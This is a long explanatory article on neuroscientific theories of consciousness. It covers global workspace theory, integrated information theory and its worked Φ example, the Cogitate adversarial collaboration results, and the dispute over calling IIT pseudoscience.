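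A high score is still a good reason to treat a patient as possibly aware, for instance by talking to them and treating their pain. Wrongly assuming that someone feels nothing is much worse than the opposite mistake.

Consciousness becomes harder to infer the less a system resembles the adult human brain. *Consciousness science* lists infants, fetuses, animals, lab-grown clusters of brain tissue and AI among the cases that a test of consciousness might one day decide. A high PCI in a monkey would be some evidence of consciousness, because a monkey's cortex is built much like ours. An octopus has no cortex, so to know whether a complex response in its brain was a sign of experience, researchers would need a theory of why complexity goes with consciousness in people.

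## What the main neuroscientific theories say

Neuroscientists who propose a theory of consciousness try to explain why some brain activity comes with experience and other activity doesn't. Most also predict where in the brain the relevant activity occurs and how soon after a stimulus it begins. The evidence for each theory comes largely from experiments designed to support it. *Consciousness science* cites a count in which only 15% of experiments on theories of consciousness challenged a theory, and only 7% tested more than one.

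### The global neuronal workspace

Bernard Baars, a cognitive scientist, proposed the first version of the global workspace theory in the 1980s. According to *What if consciousness is not an emergent property of the brain*, he borrowed the idea from artificial intelligence systems in which specialised programs shared information through one central resource. In his view, the brain has many specialised processes that work unconsciously and at the same time, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. Someone who consciously reads the word "lemon" can therefore say it, remember it, translate it or add it to a shopping list.

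Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues turned this into a theory about neurons, the global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). The workspace consists of cells whose long fibres connect distant areas, especially in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, set out three conditions that a visual stimulus has to meet to become conscious:

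1. Neurons in the visual cortex represent its features by firing.
2. Their activity is strong enough, and lasts long enough, to reach the parietal and prefrontal cortex.
3. Signals going up from the visual cortex and signals coming back down reinforce each other until the activity sustains itself across much of the brain.

Dehaene calls this last step ignition, and simple arithmetic shows why it would be sudden. If half of any activity returns after each trip round the loop, one unit produces a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2, and the response dies away. If 1.1 units return for every unit sent out, the activity grows until something stops it. Much of the feedback in the workspace passes through NMDA receptors, which let in more current when the receiving cell is already active. A slightly stronger stimulus can therefore make the activity grow instead of dying away.

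*Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* describes a computer simulation of this process. Very brief stimuli caused a short pulse that went no further than the model's two lowest areas. When a stimulus lasted longer than a threshold duration, firing spread to the two higher areas and kept itself going. The neurons that ignited together also inhibited neurons coding for other objects. According to the review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, this inhibition prevents several ignitions from happening at once. It would explain why people in rivalry experiments mostly see one image at a time.

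If the theory is right, seen and unseen words should produce similar activity at first and diverge between 200 and 500 milliseconds after they appear. Gaillard and colleagues looked for this in ten people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains. They flashed words for 29 milliseconds, either between two masking patterns, which made the words invisible, or without the second pattern, which left them visible. When patients had to judge whether a masked word was emotionally positive or negative, they did no better than chance. The researchers then counted the recording sites where a word made a detectable difference:

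| Lobe | Sites | Responded to invisible words | Responded to visible words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital | 55 | 40% | 76% |
| Temporal | 78 | 14% | 63% |
| Parietal | 24 | 17% | 50% |
| Frontal | 19 | 32% | 95% |

For about the first 200 milliseconds, visible and invisible words produced very similar activity at the back of the brain. The effects of invisible words then faded. They lasted 60 milliseconds on average, compared with 378 for visible words. Distant brain sites also became more synchronised when the word was visible.

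GNWT predicts this pattern, but Gaillard and colleagues acknowledge two other possible reasons for it. The second mask degrades the word inside the visual system, so the rest of the brain received a poorer signal from the invisible words. Patients could also do the task only with words they had seen, so some of the frontal activity may come from doing the task. The study had only 19 frontal recording sites, and none in large parts of the prefrontal cortex.

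Later researchers tried to separate seeing from responding. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies in which patients looked at faint stripes but could not prepare their answer for 650 milliseconds. The prefrontal cortex still responded more strongly to stripes that patients saw than to stripes they missed. In the second study, responses in the side of the prefrontal cortex began at either of two typical times. The earlier responses may reflect seeing, and the later ones what people do afterwards. The delay removes hand movements from the comparison, but patients still knew they would have to report. This matters because the P3b, which Dehaene interprets as a sign of ignition, seems to depend on reporting.

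### Integrated information theory

Most neuroscientists start from the brain and ask which part of its activity comes with experience. Giulio Tononi, who devised integrated information theory (IIT), starts from experience and asks what a physical system would have to be like to account for it. He begins with the claim that experience exists, and adds five properties that he thinks every experience has. These are the axioms, as the 2023 version of the theory gives them:

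- Intrinsicality: an experience exists for the one who has it.
- Information: it is specific, so seeing a blue wall differs from every other experience.
- Integration: it is a single whole. Seeing a red apple is not seeing a colourless apple and, separately, some red.
- Exclusion: it is definite, with some things in it and everything else left out.
- Composition: it has structure, such as a lamp to the left of a book.

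Tononi then turns each axiom into a requirement on the physical system. For example, integration becomes the requirement that the system's parts together have causes and effects they would not have separately. Critics have attacked both the axioms and their translation into physical requirements. The philosopher Tim Bayne doubts that all the axioms are self-evident, and someone who accepts them could still derive different requirements from them.

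Φ (phi) measures how far a system is integrated in this sense. David Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 version is the easiest to work through. Suppose two units, A and B, are each on or off, and each copies the other at every step. If A is now on and B is off, then one step ago A was off and B was on. Without knowing the present state, there are four equally likely past states. Knowing it leaves only one, so the whole system specifies log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about its past.

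Now consider each unit alone. A's present state came from B, so it says nothing about what A was doing before, and the same goes for B. Each unit specifies 0 bits about its own past. Balduzzi and Tononi compare the whole with its parts using

Φ = Σ p(s) × log₂[p(s) / q(s)],

where the sum runs over the possible past states s, p(s) is the probability that the whole gives to a past state, and q(s) is the probability that the parts give it when considered separately. Here p is 1 for the actual past, and the parts can do no better than ¼, so Φ = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

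If each unit copies itself instead, the whole still specifies 2 bits about its past. But A alone now specifies 1 bit about its own past, and B alone specifies 1 bit about its own, so the parts together specify as much as the whole. Both p and q are 1 for the actual past, so Φ = log₂ 1 = 0. On this theory, the two units would not form a single subject.

The example also shows why silent neurons matter in IIT. If both of the units that copy each other are off, they must both have been off one step earlier, and Φ is still 2. So under IIT, a neuron that could have fired but stayed silent still contributes to experience. Disabling some silent neurons should change what a person experiences, even if every other neuron keeps firing exactly as before. Few other theories have this consequence, and checking it would be a very good test of IIT if anyone could do it.

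In a system of more than two units, Φ depends on the weakest place to cut the system into parts. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n units into two groups, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 units. The calculation also requires knowing how the system would behave from every possible state, and it has to be repeated for every subset of units because, according to the theory, only the subset with the highest Φ is conscious. Nobody can do this for a human brain. Later versions of the theory count effects as well as causes and compare probabilities differently, so the same two units may not have a Φ of 2.

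Supporters of IIT cannot calculate Φ for the brain, so they reason from its wiring. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) explain that sensory areas have lattice-like connections, in which neighbouring cells share many inputs and outputs. IIT's supporters expect such a lattice to be especially hard to split into independent parts, so they expect the neural correlates of consciousness to lie mainly in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, including parts of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. They also expect activity there to last as long as the experience, with nearby areas synchronised.

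GNWT's supporters expect a brief ignition when someone sees something, after which the workspace maintains the content while the person stays aware of it. Gibbons and colleagues, who include leading supporters of both theories, write that a second ignition should occur at the end of a stimulus only if the person notices that it has gone. Stockart and colleagues say GNWT predicts activity at both the start and the end, so specialists don't agree on exactly what the theory implies.

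Some evidence fits IIT well. The cerebellum's circuits work largely in parallel, which should give it a low Φ and would explain why it contributes so little to consciousness. The perturbational complexity index, which separates conscious from unconscious people well, grew out of Tononi's ideas. But neither result is specific to IIT. GNWT also implies that widespread communication fails in an unconscious brain, and the cerebellum has few of the long-distance loops that a workspace needs.

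Recordings from the visual system favour the back of the brain more directly. In ten patients who saw faces and houses for varying lengths of time, Stockart and colleagues report, researchers could decode what was on the screen from occipital and lower temporal areas for as long as it was there. In frontal and parietal areas they could do so only briefly after it appeared. But the patients always saw the pictures, so the study could not separate experience from unconscious processing that lasts equally long. And even if activity at the back of the cortex follows an experience perfectly, IIT's supporters still have to show that the experience needs nothing at the front. (Critics also object, in what they call the unfolding argument, that a system with no feedback could behave identically and have a Φ of 0, which a later section covers.)

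### Feedback, monitoring and prediction

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory also places visual experience at the back of the cortex, but holds that feedback is enough to produce it. In monkeys, a first wave of signals sweeps from the earliest visual areas to the highest ones in about a tenth of a second. Lamme thinks this sweep is unconscious, and that experience begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones. On his account, the prefrontal cortex doesn't have to be involved, so people may briefly experience more than they can report.

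Masking experiments support him. Single-neuron recordings in monkeys show that a mask interrupts the later activity and leaves the first sweep mostly intact. An early EEG signal also supports him. It survives when people don't need the stimulus for their task, and *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* places it about 200 milliseconds after the stimulus.

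A study of six patients is harder to fit in. People were more likely to say they saw a degraded picture if they had seen a clear version beforehand or if the picture itself was made clearer. Six of seven sites in the higher visual cortex responded to the picture's clarity, but none responded to the earlier viewing. According to Stockart and colleagues, this could mean that the activity at these sites comes before experience and is not part of it. Alternatively, the earlier viewing may have changed only what people said they saw.

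Higher-order theorists such as David Rosenthal and Hakwan Lau think that sensory activity alone is never enough for consciousness, wherever in the brain it spreads. On their view, a person sees red consciously only if the brain also represents itself as seeing red, probably with help from the prefrontal cortex. Blindsight fits this view, since people who have it can respond to things they don't think they see. In 2006 Lau and Richard Passingham found two viewing conditions in which people identified shapes equally well but differed in how often they said they had seen them. Part of the left prefrontal cortex was more active in the condition with more reported seeing. The experiment separates awareness from accuracy better than most, but the extra activity could come from people judging their own vision rather than from awareness itself.

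The prefrontal activity could point to activity in the visual cortex rather than contain the redness itself, so a failure to decode colours from the prefrontal cortex would not refute the theory. A more difficult case is when a person has a higher-order representation of seeing red but nothing in their visual cortex represents red. Rosenthal accepts that the person would experience red. Critics find this implausible because it means the visual cortex is not essential to the experience.

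Predictive theories start from the idea that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals. The best guess combines an expectation with the evidence, each weighted by its reliability. Suppose someone expects a cup of tea to be at 60 °C, their fingers signal 40 °C, and their brain trusts the expectation three times as much as the signal. The combined estimate is

(3 × 60 + 1 × 40) / 4 = 55 °C.

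On such a view, the person feels the estimate. In active inference, Karl Friston's version, the brain also acts to reduce its errors, for instance by moving the eyes to check a guess. Anil Seth has extended the idea to the body, so that an emotion is a guess about the body's condition. In his theory of neurorepresentationalism, Cyriel Pennartz regards experience as a rich model of the body and its surroundings that helps a creature plan. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares this theory with active inference and IIT.

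These ideas explain illusions well, but the brain makes many predictions that people aren't aware of, such as those that keep them balanced. So a predictive theorist still has to say which predictions are conscious. The review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* describes one answer, that ignition happens when the brain has gathered enough evidence for one hypothesis. Because this answer uses GNWT's mechanism, much of the evidence for GNWT would also support the predictive theory.

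### Whether experience begins below the cortex

All these theories concern mainly the cortex. The neuroscientists Marshall Devor and Mark Baron think these theories treat the brainstem mainly as a power supply for the cortex (Dolan 2026, *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*). In a 2026 paper in *The Neuroscientist*, Devor and Baron argue that the brainstem itself generates the most basic form of experience.

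As Dolan explains, Devor and Baron separate the things a person is aware of, such as sights and memories, from the "me inside" that remains when the person closes their eyes and blocks their ears. They place only the "me inside" in the brainstem, so their theory is closer to an account of the state of consciousness than of its contents, and the cortex could still determine what a person sees. They reserve the term "phenomenal consciousness" for the "me inside", though most philosophers would also count the redness of a tomato as phenomenal.

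Their best-known argument is that stimulating the cortex seldom causes pain, although it can produce sights and sounds. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* cites a study of 164 patients in which only 60 of 4,160 stimulations, or 1.4%, caused pain. In an earlier paper, *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem*, Baron and Devor add that epileptic seizures rarely begin with pain. One patient could also still feel pain despite extensive damage to the areas usually associated with it.

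But stimulating the back of the insula, a fold deep in the side of the cortex, can cause localised pain that patients describe as burning, stinging or cramping, according to *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain*. Stimulating the cortex rarely causes pain overall, partly because most electrodes are outside this area. Pain may also depend on a pattern of activity across many areas that an electric current rarely reproduces. Even if pain does arise outside the cortex, that alone would not show that it arises in the brainstem.

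Devor and Baron also rely on their work with anaesthetics. They report in *From molecule to oblivion* (Baron and Devor, 2023) that rodents quickly lose consciousness when a minute dose reaches one small cluster of brainstem cells, and that destroying the cluster makes them relatively insensitive to the same drugs in the bloodstream. The cluster seems to work as a switch, and Ibraheem, Vaso and colleagues (2025) report in *Loss-of-consciousness* that damage there also affects sleep and fainting. But the cluster could control consciousness without producing it, so anyone who thinks that the brainstem only keeps the cortex running would expect the same result.

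Children with hydranencephaly are born without much of the cortex, yet some respond to familiar people, show preferences, and react in ways that look like joy or pain (Starr, 2026, *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*). If these children have experiences, any theory that requires a large working cortex is wrong. Their behaviour can't settle whether they do, because unconscious processes can also guide behaviour. Some of the children also have patches of cortex left, so they aren't a clear test of whether consciousness needs the cortex. The question also affects estimates of when consciousness begins. The review *When does consciousness arise* (2026) suggests that a primitive feeling may emerge in the third trimester of pregnancy, because the subcortical structures mature long before the cortex.

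Better evidence for the role of the thalamus comes from people who can say what they saw. In *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop*, Fang, Dang and colleagues (2025) recorded from the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex at the same time while five patients looked for very faint stripes. Starting about 200 milliseconds after the stripes appeared, activity in the thalamus differed depending on whether the patients saw them. The difference appeared earlier and was stronger in the intralaminar and medial parts, which include the region whose stimulation roused Redinbaugh's anaesthetised monkeys. Statistical analysis suggested that signals ran mainly from these parts to the prefrontal cortex.

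In a later letter, *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), several of the researchers go much further, calling these nuclei the true "gatekeepers" of conscious perception and saying that the study overturned the traditional view. The study is too limited to support that. It had only five patients, who reported what they saw on every trial, and doctors chose the electrode sites for medical reasons, so other areas may have acted earlier but gone unrecorded. Still, *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* also points to a role for the thalamus. It describes neurons in and near the thalamus that respond differently to faint touches that patients feel and ones they miss. Such a role is compatible with the cortical theories. GNWT already includes loops between the thalamus and the cortex,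 and *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* presents a circuit model that could fit ignition, higher-order theory, recurrent processing or IIT.

### Which theories are physicalist

Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) is physicalist in the ordinary sense. Gaillard and colleagues propose that people experience the global availability of information as a conscious state. This is a functionalist view, because it makes experience depend on what the brain does with information. Higher-order and predictive theorists are usually functionalists too. Lamme ties experience to a kind of neural process, which is closer to identity theory.

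A property dualist could still accept GNWT's mechanism and treat its link with experience as a law of nature. Chalmers proposed something similar in 1995, when he suggested that the structure of experience matches the structure of the information available for controlling behaviour. Devor and Baron's brainstem proposal is mainly about location, so a dualist could accept that too.

Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies each experience with a structure of causes and effects, but it differs from the usual identity theory because it starts from experience rather than matter. Tononi holds that experience is the one thing that certainly exists, and that it exists intrinsically, for itself. He uses "physical" to mean only the power to affect things and be affected by them, which an observer can discover by manipulating them. He concludes that only a system with higher integrated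 information (Φ) than any overlapping system exists in its own right. On this view, a rock exists only for the conscious beings who observe it, and a person's neurons do not produce their experience but are how it appears to an observer.

Kastrup says something similar about brains, though Tononi doesn't propose a single universal mind that splits into people. IIT also overlaps with panpsychism, since it implies that two units that copy each other would have a minimal experience. But a heap of sand would have none, because its grains specify very little together. IIT's exclusion postulate also implies that the neurons in a conscious brain have no experiences of their own. Under IIT, then, large experiences are not made of small ones, so the combination problem does not arise.

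Tononi holds that a person's decision, and not their neurons, is the true cause of what they do, which reverses Kim's exclusion argument. Since he doesn't expect any neuron to depart from the known laws of physics, the evidence for causal closure doesn't count against his view. Pedro Mediano and colleagues use the name "weak" IIT for the search for measures of integration that track consciousness. This search doesn't assume that an experience is a cause-effect structure, so a physicalist can take part without changing their mind about what exists.

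## How rival theories have been tested against each other

Researchers who test a theory of consciousness usually find evidence for it. One worrying reason, according to Mudrik (2025), is their choice of methods. She and her colleagues compiled a database of more than 400 experiments and could predict which theory an experiment would support from its methods alone, without using its results. For example, researchers who ask people to press a button whenever they see a picture are more likely to find frontal activity than those who don't.

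In Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, the philosopher Tim Bayne repeats a joke that theories of consciousness are like toothbrushes, because everyone has one and nobody wants to use anyone else's. He and Anil Seth listed 22 neuroscientific theories in 2022.

In 1998, Koch bet Chalmers a crate of fine wine that researchers would find the neural basis of consciousness within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) describes Koch conceding on a stage in New York by handing Chalmers a bottle of Madeira. (They then made a similar bet for 2048.) At the same event, researchers presented the first results of an experiment that tested two theories against each other. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) calls it a "stagy showdown" without a winner.

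Rival theories of consciousness have been tested against each other in adversarial collaborations, in which rivals design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. Daniel Kahneman had promoted the idea in psychology. The Templeton World Charity Foundation set up five such collaborations on consciousness. The first, Cogitate, tested global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) and integrated information theory (IIT).

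### The Cogitate experiment

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report results from 256 people. fMRI was used on 120 of them, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields that brain currents produce, on 102. The other 34 had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains. fMRI locates activity more precisely than MEG but tracks its timing less precisely. Electrodes measure both location and timing precisely, but only where doctors have placed them.

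Everyone saw clear pictures, one at a time, for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. The pictures showed faces, objects, letters or made-up symbols that looked like letters, with 20 of each kind in front, left and right views. In each block of trials, people watched for two targets. When the targets were a particular face and a particular object, the other faces and objects were relevant to the task, but the letters and symbols were not. In other blocks, the targets were a letter and a symbol, and the faces and objects became irrelevant.

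This design lets researchers check whether a brain signal appears when people see something but have no reason to respond to it. In a separate experiment, the team gave people a surprise memory test and confirmed that they had been conscious of the irrelevant pictures too.

Dehaene, Tononi, Koch and other supporters of the two theories helped to choose the predictions, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data. With fMRI and MEG, these teams used a third of the usable data to settle their methods and reported results from the other two thirds. The main predictions were:

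| Question | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Where can a classifier read what people see? | Best from the back of the cortex, with no gain from adding the prefrontal cortex | From the prefrontal cortex too |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex ignites 0.3–0.5 seconds after the picture appears and again after it disappears |
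| Which areas synchronise? | Higher visual areas with the earliest ones, for as long as the picture lasts | Higher visual areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

To pass on the first question, a theory needed both the category of a picture and its orientation to be decodable from the theory's brain areas. On the second, the predicted pattern had to appear for at least one feature, such as category. Ferrante and colleagues call this approach lenient. They also gave the predictions different weights. The first was not critical for IIT, because IIT concerns what a system is for itself, not what an outsider can decode from it.

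### Reading faces and orientations

The researchers trained a classifier to tell from brain activity whether people were seeing faces or objects. They trained it on trials where the pictures were irrelevant to the task, then tested it on trials where they were relevant. With electrodes at the back of the cortex, it was right more than 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and it worked for roughly as long as the picture was shown. With electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, it was right about 70% of the time, and only briefly. With fMRI, accuracy was about 75% for the back of the cortex and 60% for the prefrontal cortex.

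So the prefrontal cortex carries some information about what people see even when they don't have to report it, which is a success for GNWT. But people might still have thought "a face" when one appeared, and Ferrante and colleagues accept that they cannot entirely rule this out. Block raised a similar objection about bored monkeys.

The results for face orientation were harder to reconcile with GNWT. Using electrodes at the back of the cortex, a classifier could tell whether a face was looking left, right or ahead about 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, after the researchers had averaged small groups of trials. It found no orientation information in the prefrontal electrodes, and the data were five to nine times more likely if that information was absent than if it was present. Prefrontal MEG signals gave 35% accuracy, barely above chance, and may have leaked from the back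 of the brain.

The prefrontal cortex may still hold information about which way a face is pointing. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons, so the signals from neurons that prefer left-facing and right-facing faces could cancel out if those neurons are close together. Ferrante and colleagues say that the lack of single-neuron recordings is a limitation.

IIT's supporters had predicted that adding prefrontal signals to those from the back of the brain would not help the classifier, and it did not. GNWT's supporters could accept this result too, because they think the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information that other areas already have.

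### While the picture stays, and when it goes

Of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown. Twelve of these, mostly in early visual areas, responded this way to every kind of picture, and the other 13 were selective for particular categories, mostly faces. Only eight of the 53 face-selective electrodes showed this lasting activity. If these electrodes are representative, only a small minority of the neurons that respond to a face keep it in experience.

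The pattern of activity at the back of the brain also distinguished faces from objects for as long as the picture lasted, so IIT passed this test. But information about which way a face was looking was weak and faded after half a second. People presumably kept seeing the face's orientation, so IIT supporters have to explain what sustained that part of the experience.

GNWT did worse on this question. In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the picture appeared and one when it disappeared. The same analysis found that pair in ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect the pattern. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode with both responses, but they came after about 0.15 seconds, earlier than predicted.

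The MEG data did not clearly support either theory's account of how a conscious experience is sustained over time. The evidence for IIT on this question therefore comes mainly from electrode recordings in about 30 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had placed the electrodes for medical reasons.

### Which areas synchronise

Two brain areas are synchronised when their electrical waves keep a steady relation to each other. On trial *j*, let θⱼ be the gap between the two waves, as an angle. The measure that both sides chose in advance, pairwise phase consistency, is

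PPC = the average of cos(θⱼ − θₖ) over all pairs of trials *j* and *k*.

If the gap is 40°, 50° and 60° on three trials, the pairs of trials differ by 10°, 10° and 20°, and the PPC is about 0.97. If the gap varies at random over many trials, the PPC is close to 0.

IIT's supporters expected fast gamma waves in the face and object areas to stay synchronised with those in the earliest visual areas. The electrodes detected synchrony only at 2 to 25 cycles per second, and it lasted less than 0.75 seconds. Most of it probably occurred because the two areas were responding to the same picture at the same time. GNWT's supporters expected brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex, but the electrodes detected none that depended on what people saw. Neither theory's prediction held on the measure that both sides had agreed to.

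The researchers then tried another measure, which tracks whether the strengths of two signals rise and fall together. On this measure, the prefrontal cortex was linked to the face and object areas at about the time GNWT's supporters had predicted. Links with the earliest visual areas were brief, contrary to IIT's prediction. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the one they registered in advance. Gibbons and colleagues nevertheless judge that GNWT did better on this question.

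### What each side said afterwards

IIT's supporters replied in the paper's supplement that the results fit their claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness, and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor global broadcasting is necessary. This claims more than the results show. Everyone expects visual areas to contain detailed visual information, and decoding can show that information is present in an area but not that the area would produce the experience by itself. Someone who thinks the visual cortex supplies the contents and the prefrontal cortex makes them conscious could accept all of the posterior results.

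Proponents of integrated information theory offered several explanations for the missing synchrony. They reasonably pointed out that only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the analysis included electrodes that did not stay active for as long as the picture was shown, but Ferrante and colleagues report similar results when they restricted the analysis to active electrodes.

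A more interesting explanation is that tiny eye movements could have hidden sustained synchrony. These movements became more common about half a second after a picture appeared. Each one shifts the image on the retina, so different neurons in the early visual areas would represent the same face. Researchers could test this by covering the early visual areas with many more electrodes and following the image as it moves.

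GNWT's supporters, including Lionel Naccache and Dehaene, replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. They stress that several analyses confirmed key predictions, including a brief ignition 200 to 800 milliseconds after a picture appeared, however long the picture lasted. That window is wider than the 300 to 500 milliseconds in the registered prediction, and many theories could accommodate a burst of activity soon after a picture appears.

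Their stronger reply is that an ignition should follow a picture's disappearance only if the person notices it. Before seeing the results, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) wrote in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* that they expected an ignition at this point "if this offset is consciously detected".

Ferrante and colleagues think the change from a face to a blank screen was so obvious that it should have left a trace in the workspace. But participants had no reason to care when a picture vanished, and after hundreds of pictures their attention may have wandered before it did. Ignitions would then have occurred at unpredictable moments, and averaging the trials would have hidden them. This is plausible, but nobody checked whether participants had noticed each disappearance. If supporters of global neuronal workspace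 theory (GNWT) can use this explanation without such a check, no missing ignition could count against the theory.

### Disturbing the prefrontal cortex in animals

The Cogitate experiment only recorded brain activity, and Gibbons and colleagues point out that it did not compare conscious with unconscious perception. Ferrante and colleagues deliberately made all the pictures easy to see, so that a theory's supporters could not blame a failed prediction on a faint picture. But this means the brain activity that tracked a face might also have occurred if people had not consciously seen it. Melloni and colleagues had planned a second experiment to address this, in which a demanding task would stop people from noticing some pictures that were physically as strong as the ones they noticed.

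The protocol that Gibbons and colleagues published in February 2026 would extend the test to two macaques and up to 20 mice. They plan to record from individual neurons in the prefrontal, parietal and sensory cortex. The monkeys will look for a particular face or object and move their eyes to a green circle when they see it. Some mice will lick a spout when they see vertical stripes, and others when they hear a certain tone. As in Cogitate, the animals will also see or hear things that don't matter to the task.

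Some pictures shown to the monkeys will last only 0.02 seconds, and a scrambled face will follow some of these to mask them. This is meant to provide the comparison that Cogitate lacked.

The researchers will also disturb the prefrontal cortex during the first half second of some irrelevant stimuli. In monkeys, they will pass a current through 16 contacts at about 100 pulses per second, which should disrupt an ignition without necessarily silencing the neurons. In mice, they can be more precise, using genetic methods to make the prefrontal cortex's inhibitory neurons sensitive to light. Shining light on these neurons makes them fire and silence their neighbours. To check that the light itself isn't causing any effect, they will also shine it on mice without the light-sensitive protein.

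A classifier will then try to identify the stimulus from activity at the back of the cortex. The rules are:

- GNWT passes if the disturbance changes how well the classifier can read the parietal cortex in monkeys, and makes it worse in mice.
- IIT passes if the classifier still does better than chance with the parietal cortex, the sensory cortex or both.

Both theories could pass under these rules, for example if accuracy changed in the monkeys' parietal cortex and fell from 90% to 70% in the mice's. GNWT's supporters expect early sensory activity to survive the disturbance. The result would be more informative if accuracy didn't change at all, because GNWT would fail, or if it dropped to chance everywhere, because IIT would fail.

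Even a clear result would not show whether the mice experienced the stimuli, because a classifier only detects information in their brain activity. A mouse might process the difference between two patterns of stripes without experiencing it, as the patient D.F. did with the angle of the slot when she posted her envelope. The researchers assume that the animals consciously perceive stimuli that last at least half a second. This is reasonable when the brain is undisturbed, but it is in doubt when they silence the prefrontal cortex.

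The protocol also treats a second ignition at the end of a stimulus as a weak commitment of GNWT, not a requirement. The researchers plan to look for signs that animals notice the end on only some trials. If neurons fire strongly after some stimuli and hardly at all after others, they will analyse the strong group separately. This deals with the possibility that subjects miss the end of a stimulus better than Cogitate did. But choosing trials because the neurons fired strongly makes the researchers more likely to find strong firing, so they need separate evidence that the animal noticed the end.

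### The other collaborations

The INTREPID collaboration compares IIT with neurorepresentationalism and active inference, two of the predictive theories. In August 2025 Corcoran and colleagues, who include Tononi, Friston and Pennartz, wrote that its main hypotheses had yet to be tested. They plan to combine the results of different experiments into a numerical measure of the support for each theory.

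Ferrante and colleagues also want a formal way to combine evidence, because they had to judge informally how much a failed MEG prediction should count against a successful electrode one. *No Support Beyond Reach* (November 2026) develops an index of how central a measurement is to each theory. Such an index could stop supporters from claiming too much credit for a result that has little to do with their theory's main claim. It would still depend on judgements about what is central, so rivals would have to agree on those before seeing the data.

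Better arithmetic can't separate rival theories that make the same predictions. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue that a failure in this kind of test counts against a class of prediction, not a single theory. For example, Cogitate's trouble finding the contents of experience in the prefrontal cortex is also a problem for higher-order theories that place them there, and its positive results in the posterior cortex also fit recurrent processing theory. The two researchers examined 12 theoretical accounts and found that explicit predictions clustered on where and when activity appears in the cortex, while very few concerned things like competition between possible actions. They chose the accounts themselves, and their own theory gives such competition a role, so their survey is better evidence that predictions cluster than that theories should make more predictions about competition.

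*Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness* (Ludwig, 2025) questions whether there should be a single winning theory. Adversarial collaborations mostly start from Crick and Koch's tentative assumption that all experience shares one mechanism or a few, and the Cogitate collaboration tested only vision.

### The pseudoscience dispute

The public presentation in 2023 provoked an unusually bitter argument, and that September 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented IIT as a leading, experimentally tested theory, when the experiments had tested only claims about the back of the cortex that many other theories share. They also thought IIT had unacceptable implications, such as that an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious. Chalmers, who has his own doubts about IIT, compared the label to dropping a nuclear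 bomb over a regional dispute.

The exchange continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, the critics argued that IIT's core claims are untestable. The many signatories included Lau, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Ian Phillips. Tononi and colleagues answered that two paradigms were in conflict, one starting from experience and the other from what the brain computes.

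The critics are right that the experiment did not directly test the mathematical core of IIT. Ferrante and colleagues themselves say that this core is difficult to test, so Cogitate tested a proposal about where in the brain it applies. But they say that GNWT's computational core is also difficult to test directly. If a theory is unscientific because only its biological proposal was tested, GNWT is unscientific too.

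Calling a theory "pseudoscience" also usually suggests that its defenders avoid the risk of being wrong. IIT's supporters took that risk by registering a prediction about synchrony and letting neutral researchers test it. The prediction failed, and the result was published in *Nature*. Their reluctance to give up the theory afterwards is ordinary, and GNWT's supporters have been just as reluctant. Barrett, Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues (2026) subtitled their paper *Integrated information theory* "the good, the bad and the misunderstood", which seems a better starting point than a yes-or-no label.

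In October 2026, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, who had both signed the 2025 comment, widened the question in a *Neuron* article titled *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?* There is some reason to doubt that they have, since the most useful discoveries include blindsight and Owen's tennis test for unresponsive patients, neither of which depended on a grand theory. But Tononi's ideas led to the perturbational complexity index, and a theory can lead to a good instrument even if it is wrong about what consciousness is.

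### Whether experience is a stream

Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on Cogitate, suspect that the field's difficulties come partly from almost everyone assuming that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious contents. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), they suggest that experience may be more like ragtime, with its offbeat notes and uneven rhythms.

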